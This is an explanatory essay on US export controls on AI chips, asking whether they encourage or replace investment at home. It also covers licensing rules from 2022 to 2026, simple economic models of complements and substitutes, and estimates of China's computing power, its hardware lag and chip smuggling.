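# Do export restrictions on AI chips bring investment at home, or take its place?

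## AI chips, export restrictions and the lead they protect

Export restrictions on AI chips are government rules that ban, license, cap or tax sales of home-designed AI hardware to foreign buyers. The main case is the United States, whose firms, chiefly Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, design most of the leading accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of these chips abroad, especially to Chinese buyers. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), it bars sales of the most advanced ones to China in order to keep an edge in the two countries' AI rivalry.

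An export restriction that works gives the country imposing it a period in which its rival has less computing power. Government and industry may use that time to build chip factories, secure supplies of memory chips and electricity, train workers and guard what they have, in which case the restriction complements investment at home. Or they may do less of all this because the rival is already falling behind, in which case the restriction is a substitute for that investment. Telling the two apart requires comparing actual investment with what would have happened without the restriction, which nobody can observe directly. A building boom that follows an export rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule caused it.

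### From design to data centre

Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia design an accelerator with specialised software, much of it from American suppliers such as Synopsys and Cadence, and send the finished files to a contract manufacturer. Nvidia owns no chip factories.

The manufacturer's factory, called a fab, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers in layers, using machines from several countries. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography equipment, which projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, and American firms have long dominated much of the rest. The fabs are mostly in Asia. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay critical of the controls, the consultant Paul Triolo writes that logic chips (the kind that calculate) are made in Taiwan, South Korea and now Japan. He writes that memory chips are made in South Korea, Japan and China, where the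 plants making them belong to South Korean companies.

An accelerator can work only as fast as memory supplies it with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips mounted right beside the processor. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung are leading makers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), some experts regard HBM as a key bottleneck in China's production of advanced chips. A separate manufacturing step called advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory stacks on one base, and much of that work also takes place in Taiwan.

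Server makers then build the packaged chips into machines, again mainly in Taiwan, and American brands such as Dell and Supermicro sell them. Some of the servers reach their users indirectly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel, Sherman and colleagues, 2026) compares Taiwan's trade statistics, which record the country a server is shipped to, with China's, which record the country where it was made. China's figure for servers of Taiwanese origin is 75 times Taiwan's figure for servers shipped to China. The customs category includes ordinary servers that no rule restricts, so the gap does not measure smuggling. But the machines that passed through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, and the analysts know of only one type of chip that costs so much.

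The last stage is the data centre, a building with cooling, network lines and a very large supply of electricity. Power is so central that the industry counts chips by how much they use. Nanos and his co-authors at the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has ended up in China, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Unlike the earlier stages, this one is not controlled by any particular group of countries. An operator can put a data centre wherever there is land and power, and a Chinese company can rent the chips inside it from home.

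The United States is therefore strong at both ends of the chain, in design and in the ownership of data centres, and also in the machines that equip the fabs, but it is weak in the middle, where the chips are made. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, a Washington think tank's analysis of the October 2022 rules, described American dependence on foreign production for all of the most advanced chips as a major worry for national security. The US government can still forbid the sale of a chip that is made in Taiwan and never enters the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over certain goods made abroad if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. Practically every advanced fab does, so the claim covers nearly the whole trade.

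### What a licence decides

An export licence is a government's permission to send specific goods to a specific buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, destinations and buyers require one. It keeps a list of controlled items and the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people that need special scrutiny. BIS reviews licence applications with other government agencies.

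A licence requirement is much weaker than a ban. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, although both were on the Entity List. That figure, from the Congressional Research Service, covers the exports BIS approved, not how much the sellers shipped.

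How strict a license requirement is depends on the reviewers' default answer. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse an application unless the applicant gives them grounds to approve it. BIS made clear in 2023 that reviewers can still consider and approve individual applications under this presumption. Under case-by-case review, officials have no default and weigh each application on its facts.

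The difference first affects whether companies apply. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved Nvidia's H200 accelerator from the first standard to the second in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, because firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). But more applications need not mean more exports. Triolo reports that, as of late February, the conditions attached to the H200 had kept approvals at zero.

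A licence also governs only what the law counts as an export, and for a long time renting computing power did not count. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over the internet fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an accelerator could therefore use the same chip over the internet in a Malaysian data centre. This practice, called remote access, remained legal for the first four years of the controls.

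### The rules from 2022 to 2026

- October 2022. BIS required licences for sending China the strongest accelerators, then Nvidia's A100 and H100, and the equipment to make advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with a slower connection between chips (400 gigabytes a second, down from 600) that fell just outside the rule.
- October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by counting a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which is roughly the same figure divided by the chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20, with less processing power but fast memory.
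- December 2024. BIS added country-wide controls on HBM and on more manufacturing equipment, and put 140 Chinese and China-linked organisations on the Entity List.
- January 2025. In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into three tiers: close partners were exempt, most others faced limits on computing power, and China, Russia and a few more faced a presumption of denial. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Formal rescission came only in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out.
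- April 2025. BIS told Nvidia, AMD and Intel by letter that chips it had previously let through, the H20 among them, now needed licences, with a presumption of denial. In August it approved the H20 and a comparable AMD chip after all, on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds.
- January 2026. BIS opened case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips, on conditions meant to protect supply to American buyers. A day before the rule took effect, President Trump put a 25% duty on imports of much the same class of chips, which, on the reading in Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), foreign-made chips would presumably have to pay on their way through the United States to China.
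- November 2026. With the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, the government began to require licences for chips bound for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and for shipments to five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion.

Controls on AI chips have generally tightened, but they have changed course several times, partly because of decisions made in China. After BIS approved the H20 in August 2025, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about the chip and effectively blacklisted another that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

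The export rules changed so often that a company deciding whether to build a plant could hardly count on any of them lasting. Chinese buyers could purchase the A800 and H800 for about a year. They could purchase the H20 for about seventeen months, then lost and regained access to it within four months. CSIS found that chip firms had already complained in 2022 that they need predictable policy because they plan research and production so far ahead.

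### As large a lead as possible

Three weeks before the October 2022 rules, the White House changed the aim of its export controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Sullivan told a technology conference that the United States had until then followed a "sliding scale", staying a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said this was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, and that the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

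A made-up example shows how much hangs on this. Suppose that the best chip doubles in speed with each generation and that a generation lasts two years. On a sliding scale the rival may always buy the chip from two generations back. Its imports then run four years behind and at a quarter of the leader's speed, this year and every year. Now suppose the government freezes the limit at the chip that is two generations old today. Four years later the rival can still buy only that chip, which by then is eight years behind and runs at a sixteenth of the leader's speed. (The example leaves out whatever the rival makes for itself, smuggles or rents.)

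Under the frozen limit, the gap grows only because the leader's chips keep improving. If progress at home stalled, the gap would stay at a factor of four however strictly officials enforced the rule. The new aim therefore depended more on American research and production than the old one had.

Sullivan's speech was consistent with that. He described four pillars of technology policy: first investment in science and industry, then talent, then protecting the country's technological advantages, which included export controls, and finally alliances. He said the public money was meant to draw in private capital, not replace it. The people who designed the restriction therefore presented it as one part of a programme of building. The speech is good evidence of what they intended, but much weaker evidence of what followed. When he gave it, Congress had authorised a record increase in funding for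 basic research, but Sullivan still had to ask it to appropriate the money.

Not everyone accepts that the controls had this purpose. Triolo cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, who says they were not designed to preserve American technological dominance. At the time, however, CSIS read them as an attempt to slow Chinese development dramatically or even freeze it. Sullivan's words and the breadth of the October rules, which covered design software and factory equipment as well as finished chips, seem to fit the CSIS reading better.

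Policy has since moved part of the way back toward the sliding scale. When the Trump administration prepared to let the H20 into China in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision by saying China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, which is the logic of the sliding scale. The H200 policy follows the same logic, since it allows chips below a performance ceiling and still bars the newest ones. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". The November 2026 rule then tightened access through rented chips but left the H200 policy in place. At the end of 2026 the United States is pursuing something between the two aims, and no official has said how large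 a lead it now wants.

### A lead and what outlasts it

Export restrictions protect a hardware lead, which is an advantage over a rival in the quantity and quality of AI computing power. Analysts often state it as the number of months the rival would need to catch up. Durable capability, by contrast, is the capacity to make, power, staff and protect AI computing even after the restriction stops working. That can happen because the rival finds a way around it, learns to make its own chips, or persuades the government to lift it.

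Two hypothetical countries each have a million accelerators of evenly mixed ages, and for simplicity every chip is worth running for five years. The first country bought all its chips abroad, while the second has a fab that produces 200,000 a year. At first they have the same hardware lead over a third country with no chips. If foreign supply then stops, the first country has 800,000 working accelerators after one year, 400,000 after three, and none after five. The second replaces its 200,000 oldest chips each year, so after five years it still has a million, and they are better than the ones it started with.

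To do this, the fab also needs lithography machines and spare parts, memory to go with its processors, engineers who know how to run it, and enough electricity to power the finished chips. If a supplier can withdraw any of these, the second country is more like the first than it looks, because a lead is only as durable as the weakest stage of the supply chain.

When the controls began in October 2022, the United States had the chip designs, much of the equipment industry and the legal power to decide who else could buy, but it relied on foreign fabs to make the most advanced chips. The controls could keep chips from Chinese buyers but could not bring a fab to Arizona or Ohio. The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden had signed that August, was meant to do that, and it set aside $52 billion for making and researching chips at home.

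## How restricting sales could raise or lower investment at home

Export restrictions might make investment at home more valuable without increasing it. A longer lead over China, for example, can make an American fab much more worth having, but the fab may still go unbuilt because the people who would pay for it do not receive the gains, or because Congress cannot agree on the funding. So although the CHIPS Act and the October 2022 export rules are naturally read as halves of one policy, it remains an open question whether one helps the other.

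### If one government decided everything

In the simplest case, a single government sets the restriction and pays for all the investment. How much it should invest depends on the return on the next dollar, not on the programme's total value. The government should invest more if a tighter restriction raises that return, and less if the restriction lowers it, even if the country is better off overall.

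In symbols, let R be the strength of the restriction, I the amount of investment, c the cost of one unit of investment and V(R, I) the total value to the country. The government chooses I to make V(R, I) − cI as large as possible. With diminishing returns, each unit of investment adds less than the one before, so the government keeps going until the last unit adds exactly c. A change in R moves that stopping point by

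dI/dR = V_RI / (−V_II)

V_II measures how the return on the next unit of investment changes as investment grows. It is negative when returns diminish, which makes the denominator positive, so the fraction has the same sign as V_RI. This cross-partial derivative measures how much a little more restriction changes the value of a little more investment. Restriction and investment are complements if V_RI is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

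Restricting sales could raise or lower investment at home, and simple assumptions can lead to either result. Suppose a government wants a lead of 24 months and sees no use in a longer one. Without a restriction, all 24 months have to come from investment. If a restriction provides 10 of them, the government needs only 14 from investment and drops the projects that would have provided the rest, so the two are substitutes. The lead is 24 months either way, but if the restriction later fails, it falls to 14 months, whereas a lead built entirely through investment would still be 24.

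Restriction can replace investment even if the government has no fixed goal. Suppose both add months to the same total, each additional month is worth less than the last, and each month gained through investment costs the same. The best total is then the same wherever the months come from, so for each month the restriction adds, the government buys one fewer through investment.

Suppose instead that the restriction lengthens the time T that the country spends in the lead, and that investment determines how much the country gets out of that time. Let the value of the lead be T√I, where I is investment and each unit costs 1. The next unit of investment adds T/(2√I). The best investment is where this equals the cost of 1, which gives I = T²/4. That is 1 unit for a two-year lead and 4 units for a four-year lead. Doubling the time quadruples the best investment, so the restriction and investment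 are complements here.

The examples differ in the purpose of the investment, which produces the lead in the 24-month case and makes use of one in the T√I case. Chip research meant to keep a country ahead looks more like the 24-month case. Data centres that win customers while a rival is short of computing power look more like the T√I case, and a fab could resemble either.

The T√I example also rather favors restrictions, because it assumes that the rule will last. If there is an even chance that the government repeals it at once, the expected time in the lead is three years instead of four, and the best investment is 2.25 units. The formula also assumes that investment pays off on the day the money is spent. If a plant takes three years to build and is valuable only during the lead, T − 3 replaces T. The best investment is then zero with a two-year lead and only a quarter of a unit with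 a four-year lead.

### When different people restrict and invest

In the United States, no single institution chooses both R and I. BIS writes the export rules, Congress approves public spending, and companies make most of the investment. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, point out that the federal government accounted for 65% of American research and development (R&D) spending in 1960, so the institution that restricted exports was also the biggest investor in new technology. By 2024 the federal share had fallen to 19%, while businesses accounted for 75%.

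A restriction can make investment more valuable to the country without leading companies to invest more. In the T√I example, a company that has a two-year lead and collects all of the value invests 1 unit. Suppose a restriction doubles the lead to four years but also closes a foreign market, which halves the share of the value that the company can collect. The company now weighs half of 4√I, or 2√I, against its costs. That is the same value as before, so it still invests 1 unit, although the country would gain most if it invested 4. If the company's share fell below half, the restriction would reduce investment.

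Politics can also keep export restrictions from leading to investment at home. A legislator who wants to be seen acting against China can vote for a tighter export rule without finding money for it, whereas a subsidy for a fab needs funding. If the rule satisfies voters who want action, it may replace the subsidy even where the two would work best together. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes Congress, the White House and the chip industry pursuing conflicting goals. In that situation, no one can match the investment to the restriction.

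Economists also use the term "strategic substitutes" for a different idea, which concerns how competing firms react to each other. In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985) call firms' products strategic substitutes if one firm's price cut or increase in output lowers what its rivals stand to gain from doing the same, and strategic complements if it raises what they stand to gain. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, reports that Chinese firms affected by a 2007 American export rule increased their R&D spending by 49.1%. This finding is about the rival's reaction, and it is compatible with American investment either rising or falling.

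### Would it have happened anyway?

If a fab, grant or power line would have gone ahead without the export restriction, the restriction did not cause that investment, even if the two complement each other.

Investment can rise even while a restriction is holding it down. Suppose a government wants a lead of 10 months and gets all of it from investment. Something then alarms the government into wanting a lead of 30 months, so it imposes a restriction worth 10 months and doubles investment to supply the other 20. Without the restriction, investment would have had to supply all 30 months, so the restriction cut investment by a third. But an observer who saw investment double as the restriction took effect could mistake the two for complements.

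Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, analyze a general version of this problem for companies that choose several management practices at once. If something the researcher cannot see makes two practices attractive to the same companies, several of the usual tests for complementarity give biased answers. Different tests can be wrong in the same direction, so agreement between them is weak evidence. Athey and Stern propose finding something that changes how attractive one practice is but is unrelated to the unseen factor. For export controls, that might be an accident of drafting that puts one product under a rule and leaves out a nearly identical one.

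### How a restriction could raise investment

Restrictions could raise investment at home most directly by redirecting scarce chips. When accelerators are in short supply, a chip that a Chinese company is barred from buying goes to another buyer, often an American data-centre operator, which then needs a building and electricity for it. The same reasoning underlies the H200 rule of January 2026, which caps shipments to China at half of sales in the United States, and the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers first access to chips. The Senate passed the bill as part of the annual defence bill, but the final text omitted it after the White House resisted it, according to Esposito and Sergi. If chips are being redirected, American buyers should wait less for them once a restriction takes hold, and American data centres should be larger than they would have been without the withheld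 chips.

Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, argues in CSIS's *Export Controls* that H200 sales to China do little to reduce the supply of chips for American buyers. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin, which is meant for American customers, uses a more advanced manufacturing process, a different type of packaging and a newer generation of memory, he writes, so barring an H200 sale does not produce an extra Vera Rubin. This is probably right for production lines that are already running. But Howell also writes that Nvidia is prioritising capacity for the newer chips, which suggests that the two products compete for at least some resources.

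Even where reallocating chips to American buyers works, it may help one kind of investment at the expense of another. An American company that gets chips because a Chinese buyer could not buy them has less reason to pay for new factory capacity, so the data centre is built sooner but the factory perhaps later.

A restriction can also create political urgency. When officials explain why a rival must not have a chip, they also show legislators why it matters, and legislators may then approve money they would otherwise have refused. Evidence for this would be legislators citing the controls, or the limited time the controls give them, when they vote to spend more than they had already planned. The CHIPS Act is a poor example because it came before the October rules. More likely, alarm about China led to both.

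Restrictions could raise investment at home by giving Washington bargaining power over foreign governments. If they need American permission to buy chips, Washington can ask for something in return. In March 2026 the Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis described a draft rule for such bargains. Officials were considering requiring countries that wanted 200,000 chips or more to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees. The Commerce Department said it wanted to follow its deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had both agreed to invest in the United States. The department withdrew the draft little more than a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

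A wealthy state might well have put money into American data centres without a licence deal. Good evidence that the deal brought in the investment would be a buyer with no earlier plan to invest, a licence withheld until the buyer committed, and then actual construction. A government can also bargain this way only with countries it is willing to sell to.

Unlike the other effects, fee income depends on sales going ahead. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the 25% tariff of January 2026 applies only to chips within two narrow bands of processing power and memory speed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. If the tariff applied to all of that, it would raise $12.5 billion a year, nearly a quarter of what the CHIPS Act set aside in total. That is an upper limit, far above what the tariff is likely to raise soon. Howell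 reported in April that Nvidia did not expect to ship meaningful quantities of the H200 to China in the near term.

The share of companies' export revenue that the government takes goes to the Treasury. It would count as investment only if Congress committed it to factories, research or power on top of what it already spends on them. *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, opposes taking any share and argues that a government that needs revenue should use ordinary taxes.

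### How a restriction could lower it

Critics of the controls most often point to lost revenue, since chip companies fund research from what they earn. *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025), a RealClearWorld essay by the former Senate trade aide Daniel Bob, cites analysts' estimates that China brought in 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue before the 2022 rules. But losing revenue reduces investment only at a company that is short of cash and cannot easily borrow. A company with more money than good projects will pay its shareholders less and build the same things. If lost revenue is reducing investment, affected companies will cut research or construction relative to similar unaffected ones, and those with the least cash to spare will cut the most.

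Studies of companies so far give limited support to the idea that lost sales reduce investment. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found lower revenue and employment at American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under controls, but no significant fall in capital spending. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no substantial evidence of harm at 30 chip companies.

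A smaller market can discourage even a company with plenty of cash from investing, because it lowers what the next project will earn. Suppose a new chip costs $10 billion to develop and would earn $9 billion at home and in allied countries and $3 billion in China, before development costs. The company would make $2 billion if it could sell to China but lose $1 billion if it couldn't, so it would drop the project. Bloomfield and Gordon describe export controls as a tax on R&D for this reason. They accept that losing a market may not change output in the short run, when chip factories are already at full capacity and Chinese orders may only raise prices, but they argue that companies plan research years ahead, when today's bottlenecks may be gone.

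That answer is reasonable, but the evidence they cite is mostly about larger markets encouraging research, and they infer that shrinking ones discourage it. The inference would be confirmed if companies with full order books and plenty of cash cancelled long-term projects in the restricted product lines but kept their other projects. The damage may also extend beyond the restricted products. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a Census Bureau working paper (2026), found that American firms affected by the 2014 controls on Russia also exported less of other products and to other countries.

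ITIF proposes a way to keep most of the market and still put American buyers first. Chip companies would wait a fixed six or twelve months after releasing a chip before taking Chinese orders for it. This might still redirect some chips to American buyers with fewer lost sales, and companies could plan around the delay. It would also fix the American lead in chips at roughly the length of the wait.

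Complacency is harder to observe because governments and companies don't announce it. They have less reason to hurry if they believe a rival is stuck. The closest evidence comes from import protection. Liebman and Reynolds (2010), in *Innovation through Protection*, studied temporary US import barriers between 1975 and 2005 and found that companies protected by temporary tariffs spent more on R&D but less on physical capital. They also discuss a theoretical model in which protection encourages investment if companies believe it will end on schedule. It can discourage investment if they expect the government to extend protection when they fail to invest, or to end it early when they succeed.

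The comparison is loose, because a tariff gives the protected company more sales at home, whereas an export restriction takes away sales abroad. But the point about end dates still applies fairly well. If Washington kept the controls until American fabs were ready, the fabs' owners would have one less reason to finish them. A sign of complacency would be companies delaying their plans when estimates of China's lag get longer and speeding them up again when a Chinese advance shortens those estimates.

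Export restrictions could lower investment at home even if they make no one feel safer, because they take up the time of Commerce Department staff, congressional committees and company lobbyists who might otherwise work on subsidies or permits. Esposito and Sergi discuss five bills to tighten controls or give American buyers priority, which is a lot of legislative effort spent on who may buy chips. Bob writes in RealClearWorld that CHIPS Act payments have lagged and thousands of export approvals have stalled, but both delays could have the same cause, such as too few staff. Stronger evidence would be investment programmes slowing down when their officials are busy rewriting export rules, while programmes run by other officials stay on schedule.

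### The case for doing both, and its critics

Supporters of the controls argue for both restrictions and investment at home, and do not usually claim that restrictions produce investment by themselves. Barath Harithas, in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, calls export controls "just one half of a paired strategy" in which they hold down China's computing power while industrial policy and foreign partnerships increase America's.

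This assumes that a lead in computing power is worth having. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. Drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, it argues that a country gains most from using a technology across its economy, not from developing it first. But using AI that widely also takes a great deal of computing power. Hsu's *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race* also puts deployment ahead of having the best processor, and concludes that electricity, data centres and cooling now matter most. If these critics are right, the United States should probably still build, but with different priorities.

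The paired strategy also needs the controls to slow China down. In *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, Macchiavelli worries that the controls push China to replace American technology faster. His opponents, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman, reply that China was seeking self-sufficiency before the current controls, which should be judged by whether China would be further along without them. They think it would be, and mention that Chinese AI developers pay double the market price for smuggled chips.

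The value of the time that controls gain depends on when transformative AI arrives. According to ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, the controls could work if it arrives within two or three years, but will probably backfire if it takes a decade or more, because China will have built its own chip industry by then. This complicates pairing controls with new fabs. Bob notes that major American plants now have timelines running to 2028 or later, about six years after the CHIPS Act. Most new fabs will come too late to matter if AI arrives quickly, and the controls may have stopped working before AI arrives if it comes slowly. The pairing makes most sense if AI arrives between those two dates, or if the investments take less time than a fab.

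Finally, Girishankar and Borman concede that the time gained through controls is valuable only if the United States uses it to invest and innovate, and they say this deserves more scrutiny. Bob argues that controls have too often "become a substitute for strategy", citing slow CHIPS payments, a shortage of skilled workers and slow permits. This evidence shows that building has been slow, but not that the controls slowed it. A shortage of workers in Arizona would have delayed a fab there even without export controls.

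Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* that controls cannot replace industrial and research policy. In their view, controls matter only while the United States and its allies have chip technology that China wants and needs, and will lose their force as China learns to make its own or to manage with something nearly as good. Because controls also reduce the revenue that chip companies use to pay for research, they conclude that only large and sustained public support at home can keep the United States ahead.

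Even if export controls lose their effect over time, the delay they cause may be worthwhile, particularly if AI advances quickly. Someone can also believe that the United States must build at home but doubt that the government should pay for it. Macchiavelli fears that subsidies would go to inefficient national champions such as Intel and would add capacity at companies far behind the leading edge. Girishankar and Borman ask whether deregulation and attracting private investment might work as well as public support.

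The argument shows that export controls and investment do different jobs, but governments may still treat one as a substitute for the other. A government can spend less on chip factories because it has an export ban, even though the ban doesn't produce any chips. Bob thinks Washington has made this mistake.

Bloomfield and Gordon propose combining stricter controls with tax credits for the industries that lose sales. They expect the credits to offset the lost incentive to do research and give companies less reason to lobby for weaker rules. They acknowledge the objection that this would give public money to some of the richest companies in the world, but say past R&D subsidies show that the government can target a credit narrowly at research. The targeting matters because a credit for research that a company had already planned would raise its profits without increasing investment.

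## Estimating how long the lead will last

A new plant can benefit from a hardware lead only if it opens before the lead ends, so its planners need at least a rough end date. Analysts estimate that date by counting each country's computing power, adjusting for chip quality, adding what the rival smuggles in or rents abroad, and projecting what the rival's own factories will make. The result is a range of dates, with most of the uncertainty caused by smuggled and rented chips.

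### Counting the chips

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100, an Nvidia accelerator that began shipping in 2022, and multiply by the number of chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, used this unit in early 2026 to add up the computing power Chinese companies had obtained.

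| Where the chips came from | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The ends of the total range are the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. The total would reach either end only if all four estimates were far off in the same direction, so the true 90% range is probably narrower.

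The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Licensed H200s have added little since. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026. The figure for rented chips is the least reliable because ChinaTalk took the known foreign data centres, the largest of which is a ByteDance and Oracle project in Malaysia, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. Rented chips are also the largest part of the total, though the November 2026 rule on them may reduce their share.

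In a companion article, another ChinaTalk writer worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese AI companies seem to need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers compared notes only after finishing. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but the second writer admits to much more guesswork than the first.

ChinaTalk compares China's 2.8 million with a world total of about 20 million. If all the rest were American, which is an overstatement, the United States would lead by about six to one, or between three and ten to one across the range. Some published ratios are much larger. IFP, a Washington think tank, forecast in 2025 that the United States would gain 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if all exports stopped and nobody smuggled. That ratio covers one year's new chips, not the accumulated stock, and it assumes that two of the channels in the table are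 closed. Selling China the B30A, a cut-down version of a newer Nvidia chip, would have reduced the ratio to less than four to one.

### From a ratio to a number of years

A sixfold lead sounds enormous, but computing power grows so quickly that it may be worth less than three years. If the leader's total doubles every D years and is r times the rival's, the rival is now where the leader was

lag = D × log₂(r)

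years ago. The research organisation Epoch AI expects Nvidia's yearly output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, which means doubling about once a year. If the American total grows at that pace, a sixfold lead is a lag of 2.6 years, a threefold lead is 1.6 years and a tenfold lead is 3.3 years. Doubling the ratio adds only one more year. The rival will need exactly this long to reach the leader's present level if it grows as fast as the leader did, and longer if it grows more slowly.

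The same formula works for single chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. Nvidia's B300 performs about five times as many 8-bit operations as Huawei's best accelerator, the Ascend 950, so at that rate Huawei is about 3.3 years behind. Epoch AI compared release dates and estimated a lag of three to four years. Huawei is also more than three years behind in memory speed. The B300 moves data to and from memory only twice as fast as the best version of the Ascend 950, but the same paper found that memory speed took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double.

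They also measured the gap between the best chips and the best ones China could buy without a licence problem. Looser American rules cut that gap from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. At the same doubling time, the lead shrank from about six and a half years to a little over two and a half.

A chip's peak arithmetic speed can overstate or understate its usefulness. By that measure the H20 is only 15% of an H100, yet ChinaTalk thinks it is arguably the better chip for running finished models because its memory is so fast. Huawei's chips probably perform worse in practice than their peak speed suggests because their software is immature. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek could not complete a training run on them even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia. Jensen Huang has argued that China can make up for weak chips by using more of them, but ChinaTalk's *No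 Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* objects that a single total is an incomplete measure of computing power. Huawei plans to link 8,192 chips into a single system, but data travelling between distant chips must cross shared and possibly congested connections, so the gain depends heavily on the task.

China's lag in AI models can be shorter than its lag in chips, because developers can partly make up for scarce chips with better methods or by training on a rival model's answers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap between Chinese models and their competitors at up to nine months.

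### How much was smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods. The first counts the missing or diverted chips in criminal cases and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales that count up for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each seemed to handle, which gives a median of 700,000.

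The result depends mostly on what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's median guess is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, influenced by evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The list of cases is also uncertain. About two-fifths of it is some 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's model allowed for the possibility that none of these chips reached China.

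The December 2026 estimate by Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, more than 1.5 gigawatts, has to be converted from power to chips before it can be compared with these figures. A criminal case against employees of the server maker Supermicro provides a rough rate. Epoch AI counts the $2.5 billion of servers in that case as about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Grunewald writes that they would have needed over 100 megawatts. At this rate, 1.5 gigawatts is at most 1.2 million chips, or 2.1 million H100-equivalents. (The higher number in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* comes from allowing one kilowatt per chip.) The converted estimate would be above the top of Epoch AI's range, although another year of smuggling could explain part of the difference.

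The public part of SemiAnalysis's evidence is trade statistics. Besides the 75-fold mismatch between Chinese and Taiwanese records, SemiAnalysis cites the average price of servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia, which rose sharply in 2026 and passed the American average. It finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade that year. At the Supermicro rate, that many servers would use somewhat more than 440 megawatts, or roughly a third of the total. The rest must come from earlier years, from routes that these statistics miss, or from private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers and that outsiders cannot check.

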